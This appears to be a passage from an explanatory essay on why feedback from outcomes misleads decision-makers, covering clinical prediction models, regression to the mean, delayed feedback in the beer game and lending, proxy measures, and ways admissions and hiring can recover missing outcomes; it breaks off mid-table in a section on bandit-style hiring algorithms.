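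### When good care makes a dangerous condition look safe

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one of the systems, which produced rules people could read, produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients.

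In the data, pneumonia patients who also had asthma died less often than pneumonia patients in general, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Using this pattern to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because a hospital that sent asthma patients home as "low risk" would have taken away the care that lowered their risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but only 8% die with the intensive care they currently receive, and 11% of other pneumonia patients die. The records contain only the 8% and 11% death rates. A model trained on them correctly predicts what will happen if doctors keep giving the same care. But if the hospital uses the model to withdraw intensive care from 1,000 patients with asthma, 120 more of them will die.

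Testing the model on more patients would not have exposed the problem. Caruana and colleagues used one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. They trained their models on about 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the others, so treating asthma as protective would have improved a model's test score.

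The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each piece of information a weight. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they could not tell what similar errors the networks had picked up. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The logistic regression model also contained the asthma error, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

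Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer type of model that shows the effect of each piece of information as a graph. It was at least as accurate as the less readable methods they tried on the same data, and it too associated asthma with a lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk. The researchers suspected that these patients had received earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before removing either pattern from the model.

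The doctors' explanation for the asthma rule was very plausible, but it was itself a judgment. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they say that such patients were "probably" admitted immediately, and probably also sought help sooner because they paid more attention to their breathing. Measuring the danger directly would require comparing similar asthma patients who did and did not receive intensive care. Assigning that care at random would be unethical, as Caruana (2017) points out, and doctors who are doing their job leave few untreated patients to study.

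The doctors caught this error because it contradicted something they already knew. They would have had less reason to question a false pattern that agreed with their expectations, so the safety of a readable model is limited by what its readers know.

Helpful treatments can also look dangerous. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) notes that models that predict disease often associate blood-pressure drugs with higher risk, although the drugs lower it. This is probably because doctors prescribe them to people who are already at higher risk. Forcing the model to use the drugs' true effect can make its predictions less accurate, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would choose a model in which the drugs appear to raise risk.

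### Warnings that look false because they worked

In the asthma case, doctors were already protecting patients before anyone built a model. A model can also prompt the treatment that makes its own forecasts look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. When doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level, the warning looks like a false alarm in the hospital's records.

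Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom the model flags 200. Without treatment, 100 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others would deteriorate. The table shows what the hospital would see if doctors treated every flagged patient:

| Effect of treatment | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Others who deteriorate | Warnings that come true | Deteriorating patients who were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
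| None | 100 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 50% | 71% |
| Prevents half of cases | 50 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 25% | 56% |
| Prevents 90% of cases | 10 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 5% | 20% |

The model is equally good in every row, but it looks worthless in the last one. Flagged patients deteriorate at the same rate as unflagged patients, so the model, which flags 20% of patients, appears to catch only 20% of cases. The hospital would see the same figures if the model flagged people at random, the treatment did nothing, and only 5% of patients were ever in danger.

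In this case, treating patients with poor forecasts helps them but lowers the model's AUC, whereas in the radiotherapy example, withholding treatment from such patients harmed them and raised the AUC.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured the effect in simulations. They took a published hospital model and real patient records, and altered the records as if doctors had treated more of the flagged patients and prevented some bad outcomes. The model's measured accuracy fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective, although its forecasts had not changed. In further simulations, a 16-percentage-point increase in the share of patients treated made the proportion of warnings that came true look about 65% lower than it really was.

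A hospital could easily respond by abandoning the model or retraining it. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that doctors may lose trust in a model that is preventing harm. Retraining may be worse, since it can turn a useful model into one that makes the asthma mistake. In the case shown in the last row of the table, a retrained model would learn that the flagged patients were no more likely to deteriorate than anyone else. It would stop flagging them, doctors would stop treating them, and 140 patients would deteriorate instead of 50. After another round of retraining, the warnings might return, much as the navigation app's forecasts kept reversing.

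HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) describes a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues based on data from 130,000 critical care admissions. After retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly classed as survivors. Models built for other purposes can also become less accurate, because they learn from the same altered records. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes the researchers calling this a "model-eat-model world".

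### Finding out whether the warnings were right

The most direct check is to hide the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and see how many of them deteriorate. Ansari and colleagues call this accurate but ethically awkward, because hiding warnings may put patients at risk once doctors rely on the model. They also reject adding data on who received treatment to the model's inputs. As with the blood-pressure drugs, the model may use treatment as a predictor of deterioration, so it would forecast higher risk for treated patients just as their outcomes improved.

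Their own proposal is to estimate how many cases the model prevented and add them back:

true share of warnings that were right = observed share + (cases prevented ÷ warnings issued)

In the last row of the table, the observed share is 5%. Adding back the 90 cases that treatment prevented among the 200 flagged patients raises it by 45 percentage points, to the original 50%. In the simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the truth. The number of prevented cases is hard to know because it requires a sound estimate of how well the treatment works and how much treatment the model added. Nobody can fully test the assumption that this estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. The formula also assumes that the model affects care only through its warnings.

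A hospital can avoid much of this guesswork if it randomises the treatment. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, used a trial of 1,518 patients leaving a Michigan hospital. Some patients, chosen at random, received a follow-up phone call, and the outcome was whether a patient had an unplanned return to the hospital within 30 days. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model from the software company Epic predicted these returns better than LACE, the hospital's existing risk index. Patients who received no call gave a fair test of both, because no call had changed their outcomes.

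Hospitals normally have no uncalled high-risk patients to compare, because many call every patient whose risk score is above a cut-off. Suspending the calls would leave the staff who make them with nothing to do. Randomising the calls keeps the staff busy but leaves fewer patients for the test. Chen and colleagues therefore used the called patients as well. They estimated each one's chance of returning without a call and how much the call had changed it, then reweighted the called patients to resemble a group that had not received calls. The usual comparison needed over 1,000 trial patients for an 80% chance of detecting Epic's modest advantage, while their method needed 200, though the size of this reduction depends on how good the estimates are.

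Hospitals may care more about whether the warnings help than whether they were right. To measure this, Balcarcel and colleagues, like van Amsterdam and colleagues, recommend a randomised trial of the model itself, which could compare whole wards or hospitals. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites preliminary results from one such trial, CONCERN, in which an early warning system reduced deaths by 35.6%. These trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Ordinary accuracy reports are much cheaper, and hospitals receive them whether or not anyone has checked how treatment affected the results.

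### Improvement that would have come anyway

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman recalls telling flight instructors in the Israeli Air Force that rewarding good performance works better than punishing mistakes. One of the most experienced instructors replied that this might be true of birds but not of flight cadets. He said that cadets usually did worse on the next attempt after he praised an excellent manoeuvre, and better after he criticised a bad one.

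The instructor had noticed a real pattern, but it would have occurred even if he had said nothing. An excellent manoeuvre usually takes some good luck as well as skill, and a terrible one usually involves bad luck. The luck is unlikely to be as extreme the next time, so the next attempt is usually closer to average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If a cadet's skill is worth 70 points on every landing, and luck adds or subtracts 10 with equal chance, each landing scores either 80 or 60. The next landing is equally likely to get the same score or the other one. An instructor who praises every 80 and criticises every 60 will therefore sometimes see decline after praise and improvement after criticism, but never improvement after praise or decline after criticism.

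The pattern can even hide effects in the opposite direction. Suppose praise really adds 3 points to the next landing and criticism takes away 2:

| First landing | Instructor's response | Average score on next landing | Apparent effect | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Praise | 73 | −7 | +3 |
| 80 | Silence | 70 | −10 | 0 |
| 60 | Criticism | 68 | +8 | −2 |
| 60 | Silence | 70 | +10 | 0 |

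The instructor compares each landing with the one before it, so praise seems to lower scores by 7 points and criticism seems to raise them by 8. The right comparison is with what happens after equally good or bad landings when he says nothing. His experience doesn't prove that criticism is harmful either. It would look much the same whether criticism helped a little, hurt a little or did nothing.

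Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, concluded from the instructors' story that chance alone will tend to reward people for punishing others and punish them for praising others, because people usually praise good performance and punish bad performance. When they gave the instructors' problem to psychology graduate students, none suggested regression as the explanation. Some proposed that praise made pilots overconfident, and others doubted that the instructors had observed the pattern correctly. The students had almost certainly studied regression, but through examples about the heights of fathers and sons.

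Another question showed how easily people take a score at face value. Kahneman and Tversky told 108 students that someone picked at random had scored 140 on an IQ test and that the score included random error, then asked them to give a range for the person's true IQ. A score that high is more likely to include good luck than bad, so the range should extend further below 140 than above it. Only 24 students gave such a range, while 73 centred theirs on 140.

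For a group of people, the amount of regression depends on how closely one performance predicts the next. If scores keep the same average and spread, and *r* is the correlation between one score and the next, the usual straight-line prediction is

expected next score = average + *r* × (this score − average)

Suppose an employer's staff average 70 in their yearly reviews, the correlation (*r*) between one year's scores and the next is 0.4, and the employer sends the lowest scorers, who average 50, on a training course. They should average 62 the next year even if the course is useless. The employer sees a 12-point improvement and may renew the course for everyone. Sending a random half of the low scorers would let the employer measure the course's effect. If those who went averaged 65 the next year and the rest averaged 62, the course raised scores by 3 points.

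Einhorn and Hogarth saw the same problem in their own field, decision analysis. Clients tend to consult analysts when things are going badly, so they are likely to do better afterwards whether or not the advice was any good. But a bad result can also be a sign of lasting change. Einhorn and Hogarth gave the example of large losses at the carmaker Chrysler. If the business was basically stable, its results should have recovered towards their usual level, but if its management and markets were deteriorating, the sensible forecast was for even larger losses.

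Timnovate's *Daniel Kahneman 1934-2024* (2024) describes how Kahneman answered the instructors with a demonstration. He drew a chalk target on the floor and had each officer throw two coins at it without looking. Those who did badly on the first throw generally improved on the second, and those who did well generally got worse. It was easy to leave out praise and criticism with coins, but an instructor who has just watched a cadet nearly crash will find it much harder to say nothing. If he criticizes the cadet, the next landing will probably seem to confirm that criticism works.

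## What delay does to learning

A flight instructor sees the next landing within minutes, but an employer may wait years to find out whether a recruit was a good choice. Such delays can reduce how much people learn, as well as postponing it, because they keep making decisions while they wait. By the time a result arrives, several decisions may have contributed to it, and others may have repeated the mistake it reveals. People who can't wait for the outcome also judge themselves by whatever they can measure early, which may be a poor guide to it.

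### Which decision caused the result?

Suppose a factory makes 100 units a month. In January the manager cuts maintenance and uses the time to make 10 more units a month. Breakdowns start in July and reduce monthly output by 25 units, from 110 to 85. If the factory switched to a new supplier in June, the manager may well blame the supplier. Restoring the maintenance would look like a mistake, because output would drop to 75 at once and stay there until the breakdowns stopped months later.

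In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman describe this kind of problem as common, since managers often have to divide resources between activities that take different lengths of time to show results. Formal models of how organisations learn typically assume that payoffs follow actions immediately. But actions often work by changing an organisation's resources and capabilities, which takes time, as *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* points out. This month's output therefore partly reflects decisions from long ago, and the manager's latest decision may not have affected it yet.

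### Ordering beer that is already on its way

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) used the Beer Distribution Game, which MIT developed to teach management students, to study how people cope with delay. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain, while the factory brews its own. Beer takes several weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Players pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar a week for each case they owe a customer. The retailer's customers want four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on, but only the retailer sees their orders.

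Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, who included students and senior executives. On average, the teams' costs were ten times higher than those of simulated players who had the same limited information and followed a simple rule with well-chosen settings. Players typically ran out of beer, ordered far too much, and then had more than they could sell. Customer demand rose by only four cases a week, but the factories' orders climbed from four cases to an average peak of 32. Economists call this growth in swings along a supply chain the bullwhip effect.

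Sterman found that a rule like this described most players' orders well:

order = expected demand + *α* × (target − stock − *β* × beer on order)

Here *α* is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to make up each week, and *β* is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The average *β* was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took account of more than two-thirds of the beer on order.

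Suppose a player is 30 cases short, orders two-thirds of the shortfall each week, and waits three weeks for deliveries. If the player ignores what is already on order, they will order 20 cases three times, or 60 in total, before any arrive. If they subtract it from the shortfall, they will order 20, then about 7, then about 2. One of Sterman's factory players behaved almost exactly like the player who ignores existing orders, and ended up with 69 cases in stock. Another factory player, whose distributor's orders rose to 50 cases a week, counted everything on order and produced smaller swings than the distributor did.

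After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. Many were shocked to see the real orders, and some refused to believe them. Few suggested their own decisions had caused the trouble, and many thought better demand forecasts would have helped. But someone who ignores outstanding orders would still order too much, even with a perfect forecast.

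Most of the players never saw a customer's order, and the orders they received from other players did rise and fall. They wrongly assumed that the swings had started with the customers.

### Is delay really to blame?

The beer game has difficulties besides delay, since players don't know what customers will want or what their teammates will do. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) reports another experiment, in which people made investment decisions alone, with the full history on screen. They too created large cycles by paying too little attention to what they had already ordered.

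Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, found that the swings persisted when all the players knew how likely each level of customer demand was. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2012) announced that customers would order exactly four cases every week. The teams started with the right amount of stock, so they only had to pass on each order they received, but their orders still swung. The swings shrank when the researchers told everyone the best policy or when computer teammates followed it, but a large majority of players still gave too little weight to beer on order. Unpredictable teammates therefore seem to explain only part of the problem.

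Croson and Donohue also found that letting players see each other's stock reduced the swings, although the evidence was borderline (*p* = 0.056). In *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, Katok and Hyndman (2023) tested this again with 484 students at two universities. At Wisconsin–Madison, sharing the information lowered the median variance of players' orders from 31 to 20. At Texas at Dallas it fell only from 20 to 18, which could easily have been chance. Some of the Dallas students had played from home. In *Response to Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, Croson and Donohue (2022) wondered whether this had contributed to the weaker result, since being in the same room may reassure players about what the others know and how capable they are.

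The replication leaves more doubt about whether sharing information reduces the swings in orders than about whether the swings occur. Customer orders in the original experiment had a variance of only about 7, so the typical player without shared information still ordered much more erratically than customers did.

Fu and Gonzalez found that performance in the game improved significantly with repeated practice, which counts against the idea that people are unable to learn in such settings. But repeat players see the whole cycle several times under the same rules, and few managers get that chance with a hiring policy.

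*Unraveling Behavioral Ordering* cites research that found the bullwhip effect outside the laboratory, in about two-thirds of firms. Some of this comes from sensible managers ordering in bulk or stocking up during promotions, rather than from misjudging delay.

### A growing lender

Delay can also make a bad rule look good even when the records are accurate. Suppose a lender doubles its lending every year, and one in five of its loans eventually defaults. The defaults are spread evenly over four years, so 5% of the loans in each group default in each of those years.

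| Loans issued at the start of | Number of loans | Defaults by the end of year four | Eventual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Year two | 200 | 30 | 40 |
| Year three | 400 | 40 | 80 |
| Year four | 800 | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 1,500 | 130 | 300 |

At the end of year four, 130 of the 1,500 loans have defaulted, or 8.7%. This is below the true rate of 20% because more than half of the loans are only a year old. Another 170 will default even if the lender stops lending.

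Delay can also make a better lender look worse. Suppose a rival also issues 1,500 loans, but spreads them evenly over the four years. Only 16% of them eventually default, at 4% a year. By the end of year four, 150 of the rival's loans, or 10%, have defaulted. Anyone comparing the two lenders' figures at that point would prefer the first lender's rule.

More experience doesn't correct the mistake while the growth lasts. If the first lender keeps doubling its lending, its observed default rate will never rise above 9.4%, because new loans always outnumber old ones. If it stops lending after year four, the rate will climb to 13.3%, then 17.3%, then 20%. A manager who took over at the start of year five would seem to have ruined a sound business, and might blame the economy, even though the loans hadn't changed.

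### When failures come first

Suppose a research funder backs 100, 200, 400 and 800 projects in successive years. In each year's group, 60% of projects succeed after four years and the other 40% fail within a year. At the end of year four, the funder has seen 600 failures and 60 successes. Only 9% of the projects with a known result have succeeded, so an excellent programme appears to be failing. If the funder closes it and cancels the unfinished projects, the other successes will never happen. This is a version of the hot stove effect in which the early results are bad because failures arrive sooner than successes, rather than because of bad luck.

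*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports an experiment on whether delay pushes people towards options that pay off quickly. The 249 participants, recruited online, ran a simulated service business, choosing how much to pay staff and how to organise their work. They could make money by keeping labour costs low, or make 50% more by investing in skilled, well-paid staff. The second strategy cost money up front and paid off later. Participants practised for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters each and then chose a final strategy.

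Participants randomly assigned to longer delays ended up closer to the low-cost strategy and earned less. Adding random variation to the results also lowered performance, but only when delays were short. Delay was far from the only influence, since the statistical models explained at most 7% of the differences between participants.

The published version of this work, *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, found that longer delays pushed experienced managers towards quick returns too. Delay and uncertainty also made people stick with the strategy they had believed in beforehand. Managers were more confident in those beliefs than other participants, so they did worse when the simulation didn't work the way they expected.

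### Early substitutes for late outcomes

Few universities or employers wait for the outcome they care about most before judging their decisions. A doctoral programme that wants good researchers may judge its admissions by first-year grades, and an employer may judge its hiring by the first annual review. Similarly, people who rate an AI system's advice before anyone has acted on it are judging it without seeing its results.

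First-year grades arrive quickly and cover nearly everyone who enrolled, but they mostly measure how well students do in courses and exams. An entrance test may predict these grades well because it measures the same thing. For example, the high GRE correlations in the psychology programme that Weissman cites were with coursework, not research.

It is tempting to assume that if a test predicts grades, and grades predict success, the test must predict success. It need not. Let *a* be the correlation between the test and the substitute, and *b* the correlation between the substitute and the real outcome. The correlation between the test and the outcome can be anywhere in the range

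*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, this range runs from −0.5 to 1. The test could favour the wrong people, for example if it picked out students who were good at learning set material but disliked open-ended research. Even if grades correlated with success at 0.9, a test that correlated with grades at 0.5 could have a validity anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. When grades are used as a substitute for success, the test is certain to have a positive validity only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1.

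Interviewers' impressions are available even sooner, but they are forecasts of how candidates will perform. An employer who decides that a recruitment campaign worked because the candidates interviewed well has not yet seen anyone do the job. Sackett and colleagues estimate that impressions from unstructured interviews account for only about 4% of the variation in job performance, and those from structured interviews for about 18%.

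Supervisors' ratings come from people who have watched the employee work, but the supervisor is often the manager who made the hire, and may remember how impressive the person seemed at the interview or not want to admit a mistake. Suppose first impressions don't predict performance, but the manager's rating weights them one-fifth and actual performance four-fifths. If the two vary equally, first impressions will correlate with the ratings at 0.24. That is higher than the estimate of 0.19 for real unstructured interviews, yet it comes entirely from the manager agreeing with their own earlier opinion. With equal weights, the correlation would be 0.71.

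A company can avoid this by having the new employee rated by someone who played no part in the hiring and hasn't seen the interview scores. That person may still judge harshly or carelessly, but their errors won't automatically make the interviews look accurate.

A substitute is good enough if it leads to the same decision as the real outcome would. In their first year, 5% of one lender's loans default, compared with 4% of the other's, so first-year defaults correctly identify the better lender three years early. But if the lender with the 5% rate started letting borrowers pay nothing for the first year, its first-year default rate would fall to zero, but its loans would be no safer.

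Early profits were a bad substitute in the simulated service business because they favoured the worse strategy. The same problem can affect aid agencies. *The effect of capability building and capability erosion delays on learning* uses a model of humanitarian work to describe how people too rarely try options that look poor at first but have long-term benefits.

Organisations can check a substitute against older groups whose final outcomes they already know. A university could check whether the students with the best first-year grades ten years ago became the best researchers. It would have to include those who left after a bad first year, or at least remember that they are missing. A substitute can be useful for one purpose and not another. Failing every first-year course is probably good evidence that a student is in trouble, even if the difference between good and excellent grades is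 a poor predictor of success in research.

### When records make delay harmless

Delay itself is arguably harmless if someone keeps records linking each decision to its result and the process stays the same. For example, if the growing lender sorts its defaults by the age of the loan, it finds that 75 of 1,500 loans defaulted in their first year, 35 of 700 in their second, 15 of 300 in their third and 5 of 100 in their fourth. Each rate is 5%, and they add up to the correct 20%, rather than the misleading 8.7% that came from mixing loans of different ages. The typical chance error in the 20% estimate is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4 points if the lender used only the 100 oldest loans.

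An early experiment gives the reply a little support. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), people managed a simulated factory whose production affected its own sales, either immediately or after a delay of two or four periods. They knew the length of the delay and the strength of the effect before each trial. They performed worse when production had a stronger effect on sales, but longer delays made no detectable difference. Only nine people completed the experiment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of delay.

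People also don't always use the records they have. Every player in Sterman's beer game kept a sheet listing their own past orders, yet most ordered as if much of that beer would never arrive. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* notes that seeing outcomes had not improved performance in earlier studies of such tasks. In its own experiment, people managed simulated software projects, and those who received cognitive feedback, which helps people understand how a task works, did best.

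A longer delay makes it harder to meet the requirement that the process stay the same. By the time a university knows which of its students became good researchers, its applicants and its teaching may both have changed. The lender has the same problem on a shorter timescale, since its estimate of 20% assumes that this year's borrowers will behave like those of three years ago. Suppose it doubled its business in year four by accepting riskier people, who default at 5% in their first year but at 10% in each of the next three. Then 280 of those 800 loans will default instead of 160, but the lender's records at the end of year four will look the same in either case.

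## How admissions and hiring have recovered the missing outcomes

A university cannot learn from its records, however good, how the applicants it rejected would have done. To find out, somebody has to accept a few such applicants and see how they do. This occasionally happens by accident, but an organisation can also do it deliberately, or use disagreements among its staff about whom to accept.

### Fifty students whom a medical school had turned down

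In 1979 the University of Texas medical school in Houston, now McGovern Medical School, enlarged its entering class from 150 students to 200. It had already made its choices, so it gave the extra places to 50 applicants it had rejected. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) write in *Belief in the unstructured interview* that an act of the legislature forced the school to expand late in the admissions season. The Battalion's *UT get OK to enroll mor in med school* (1979), however, reported that the school had "received approval" to expand, and McGovern Medical School's *Timeline* mentions state funding for classes of 200.

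The medical school had initially rejected these students largely because of unstructured interviews, in which interviewers choose their own questions. In a 1987 paper, DeVaul and colleagues compared them with the students the school had initially accepted. By the end of medical school and one year of postgraduate training, the two groups showed no meaningful differences in dropout, academic performance, clinical performance or honours.

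Both groups went through the same school, so nobody could mistake a difference in training for a difference in ability. Because the school added places, it could make the comparison without turning away anyone it preferred.

Dana concludes in *Against Job Interviews* that the interviewers' judgment added nothing relevant to the admissions process. That conclusion is a little too strong for a sample of 50 students. With groups of 150 and 50, the difference in average performance has a typical chance error of about 0.16 standard deviations. Suppose the 50 had scored one standard deviation lower in their interviews. If interviews had a validity of 0.5, the 50 should have performed about half a standard deviation worse, which the study would probably have detected. If the validity was 0.19, Sackett and colleagues' estimate for unstructured job interviews, the expected gap was only 0.19 standard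 deviations, which chance could easily have hidden. The Houston case is therefore good evidence that the interviews were not highly valid, but not that they were useless. Medical training may also have narrowed any initial gap.

Dana notes that all 50 had reached the interview stage, so their success doesn't show how applicants rejected earlier for poor grades or test scores would have done. About 2,300 people had applied for the 150 places in the previous class, and the success of these 50 doesn't show that Houston could have chosen its students at random from all the applicants.

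### Schools that ignored their own interviews

Cornell University's veterinary college decided in 1988 to stop interviewing applicants, partly because it doubted that its many interviewers were treating people alike. Kelman and Canger (1994), in *Validity of Interviews for Admissions Evaluation*, used the change to test the old interviews. They asked the clinicians who supervised final-year students to fill in the same rating forms the interviewers had used four years earlier. For 78 students, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was −0.068.

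Those 78 had all been good enough to get in, so selection could have hidden some of the interview's validity. Comparing whole classes avoids this problem. Clinicians gave the last interviewed class an average of 15.09 points out of 22, and the next class, which Cornell had admitted without interviews, an average of 14.62. The difference is about the size of the typical chance error, but it is also compatible with a real benefit of a point or so. The comparison assumes that the applicants and the clinicians' standards did not change between the two years. Kelman and Canger add that four years of teaching could have erased any difference at admission.

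A better design is to interview every applicant but ignore the interview scores when admitting some of them. According to *WHAT PREDICTS GOOD CLINICAL PERFORMANCE?*, the medical school in Newcastle, New South Wales, did this for five years. It gave applicants a long structured interview but admitted half of its students on marks alone. This let in some people with very low interview scores, and the school could then see what happened to them. The review cites Newcastle as evidence that careful selection can reduce the number of students who leave.

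The wider evidence on interviews is mixed. *Assessing Personal Qualities in Medical School Admissions* (Albanese, Snow and colleagues) describes one study in which interviews explained 10.4% of the variation in students' clinical ratings, twice as much as the next best predictor, but did not predict their scores in a national exam. Another study compared 56 students who had left medical school with 56 similar students who had finished. The leavers' overall interview ratings were 3.11 standard deviations lower. Taken literally, that gap means an interviewer would have rated the finisher above the leaver in about 99 of 100 pairs. Interviews have not predicted outcomes nearly that well anywhere else, so the size of the effect is hard to believe, even if the direction is right.

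Houston's result should therefore count against the interviews Houston held. Albanese and colleagues report that interviewers agree more when they follow a structure, and an interview can hardly predict much if two interviewers score the same person differently.

### Accepting some rejected applicants at random

An employer can recover the missing outcomes without waiting for a legislature. The modestly skilled employer with 1,000 applicants and 200 places doesn't know that about 56% of the 800 applicants it rejected would have succeeded, but it could estimate that figure by hiring some of them at random.

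The table shows how chance error and the number of successful hires would change with the number of random hires, using the same formula for chance error as before. It assumes that the employer still has only 200 places and makes room for the random hires by giving up its lowest-ranked choices, about 70% of whom would have succeeded.

| Rejected applicants hired at random | Typical chance error in their success rate | Successes lost that year |
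|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 3 |
| 50 | 7 points | 7 |
| 100 | 5 points | 16 |

The employer can't learn much from twenty random hires, because their observed success rate could easily fall anywhere between 35% and 78%. That range includes 75%, the rate among the people the employer chose, so the employer could not rule out that its judgment was worthless. With 100 random hires, the range narrows to about 47% to 66%, and the employer can be fairly confident that the people it chooses succeed more often than those it turns away. It can also fill in the rest of the missing row. The fifth of applicants it chooses succeed at a rate of 75% and the other four-fifths at about 56%, which gives the true base rate of 60%.

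The number of hires needed depends on the precision the employer wants and hardly at all on how many people it rejects. A firm that turned away 80,000 people would also need about 100. A small firm could hire 20 a year for five years if the job and the applicants stayed much the same.

The draw can give some applicants a better chance than others. Suppose the employer thinks half of the 800 are clearly unsuitable. It could draw 40 people from the more promising 400 and 10 from the rest, then count each of the 40 as ten applicants and each of the 10 as forty. This puts fewer unpromising people into the job, but makes the estimate rougher for the group the employer knows least about. Every group must still have some chance of being drawn, because weighting can't make up for a group with no outcomes.

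This depends on treating the random hires like everyone else. Managers who know who they are may give them worse assignments and less help, making the employer's low opinion come true. The people drawn must also take the job. If the best of them decline because they have other offers, those who accept will make the rejected applicants look worse than they were as a group.

### What lenient screeners reveal

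Many organisations already run something like an experiment without meaning to. Suppose a firm deals out applications at random to two screeners, 1,000 each. The strict screener picks 50 people to interview and the firm hires 10 of them. The lenient screener picks 100 and the firm hires 15. Because the two piles are alike, the difference between them comes from the 50 extra interviews, which produced five extra hires. So the applicants whom the lenient screener would interview and the strict one would not have about a 10% chance of being hired:

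success rate of the extra cases = difference in successes ÷ difference in acceptances

The same reasoning works for judges who decide which defendants to release before trial. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 miss their court dates, while a strict judge releases 60 of 100 and nine miss theirs. The 20 extra releases led to seven more missed court dates, a rate of 35%. Researchers can calculate this rate from the judges' ordinary decisions, without having anyone released for a study.

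The calculation can go wrong if the judges differ in whom they would release as well as how many. For example, the lenient judge might release 30 people whom the strict judge would detain, but detain 10 whom the strict judge would release. The lenient judge still makes 20 more releases and sees seven more failures. But the failure rate of those 30 people could be as low as 23%, if none of the strict judge's nine failures were among the 10, or as high as 53%, if all nine were. The method also fails if the judges affect defendants in some other way, such as the lenient one imposing fewer conditions on the people released. And it can't estimate the failure rate of defendants whom even the most lenient judge would detain.

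Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied this method to a large American company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company randomly assigned applications to screeners, who decided whom to interview without meeting the applicants. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th percentile. Leniency was unrelated to applicants' race, sex or degrees, as it should be under random assignment.

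If screeners have any skill, applicants passed by a strict screener should be more likely to be hired, because strict screeners pass only those they rank highest. At this company, applicants who got past a strict screener were no more likely to be hired than those who got past a lenient one, and if anything slightly less likely. This suggests that the screeners' rankings were almost useless for predicting who would get the job. No single screener could have discovered this, because each handled an average of 156 applications, which at the company's usual rates means about eight interviews and one hire.

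### Hiring as a bandit problem

A gambler facing several slot machines has to decide how long to keep playing the one that has paid best and when to try the others. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. Exploitation means choosing what looks best now, and exploration means choosing partly to learn. Li and colleagues treat each interview as a pull on a machine, and the information in the application as a clue to how likely the interview is to succeed.

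They compared two screening algorithms. The ordinary one learns from past interviews which applicants the company tends to hire, then picks those with the highest predicted chance. It updates itself as new results come in, but never picks anyone for the sake of the result. The exploring algorithm starts with the same predictions and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × *B*

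*B* is large for applicants who are unlike the people the company has interviewed before. If the algorithm knew only one fact about each applicant, *x*, and the average among past interviewees was *x̄*, it would be

*B* = |*x* − *x̄*| / √(Σ(*xⱼ* − *x̄*)²)

where the sum runs over all past interviewees. The top of the fraction is how unusual the applicant is. The bottom grows as the company interviews more people who differ from each other, so the bonus shrinks as evidence builds up. The multiplier of 1.96 is the one statisticians use for a 95% confidence interval, and the score is roughly the most optimistic figure that the data still allow.

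To see how the bonus works, suppose the algorithm uses only one fact, whether an applicant has an unusual background, as 100 of 2,600 past interviewees did. It predicts that applicants with an unusual background have a 5% chance of being hired and the rest a 15% chance. The company then interviews 300 more people with unusual backgrounds, and the 5% prediction proves right.

| Past interviewees with the unusual background | Score for the usual background | Score for the unusual background |
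|---|---|---|
| 100 of 2,600 | 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16 | 0.05 + 0.19 = 0.24 |
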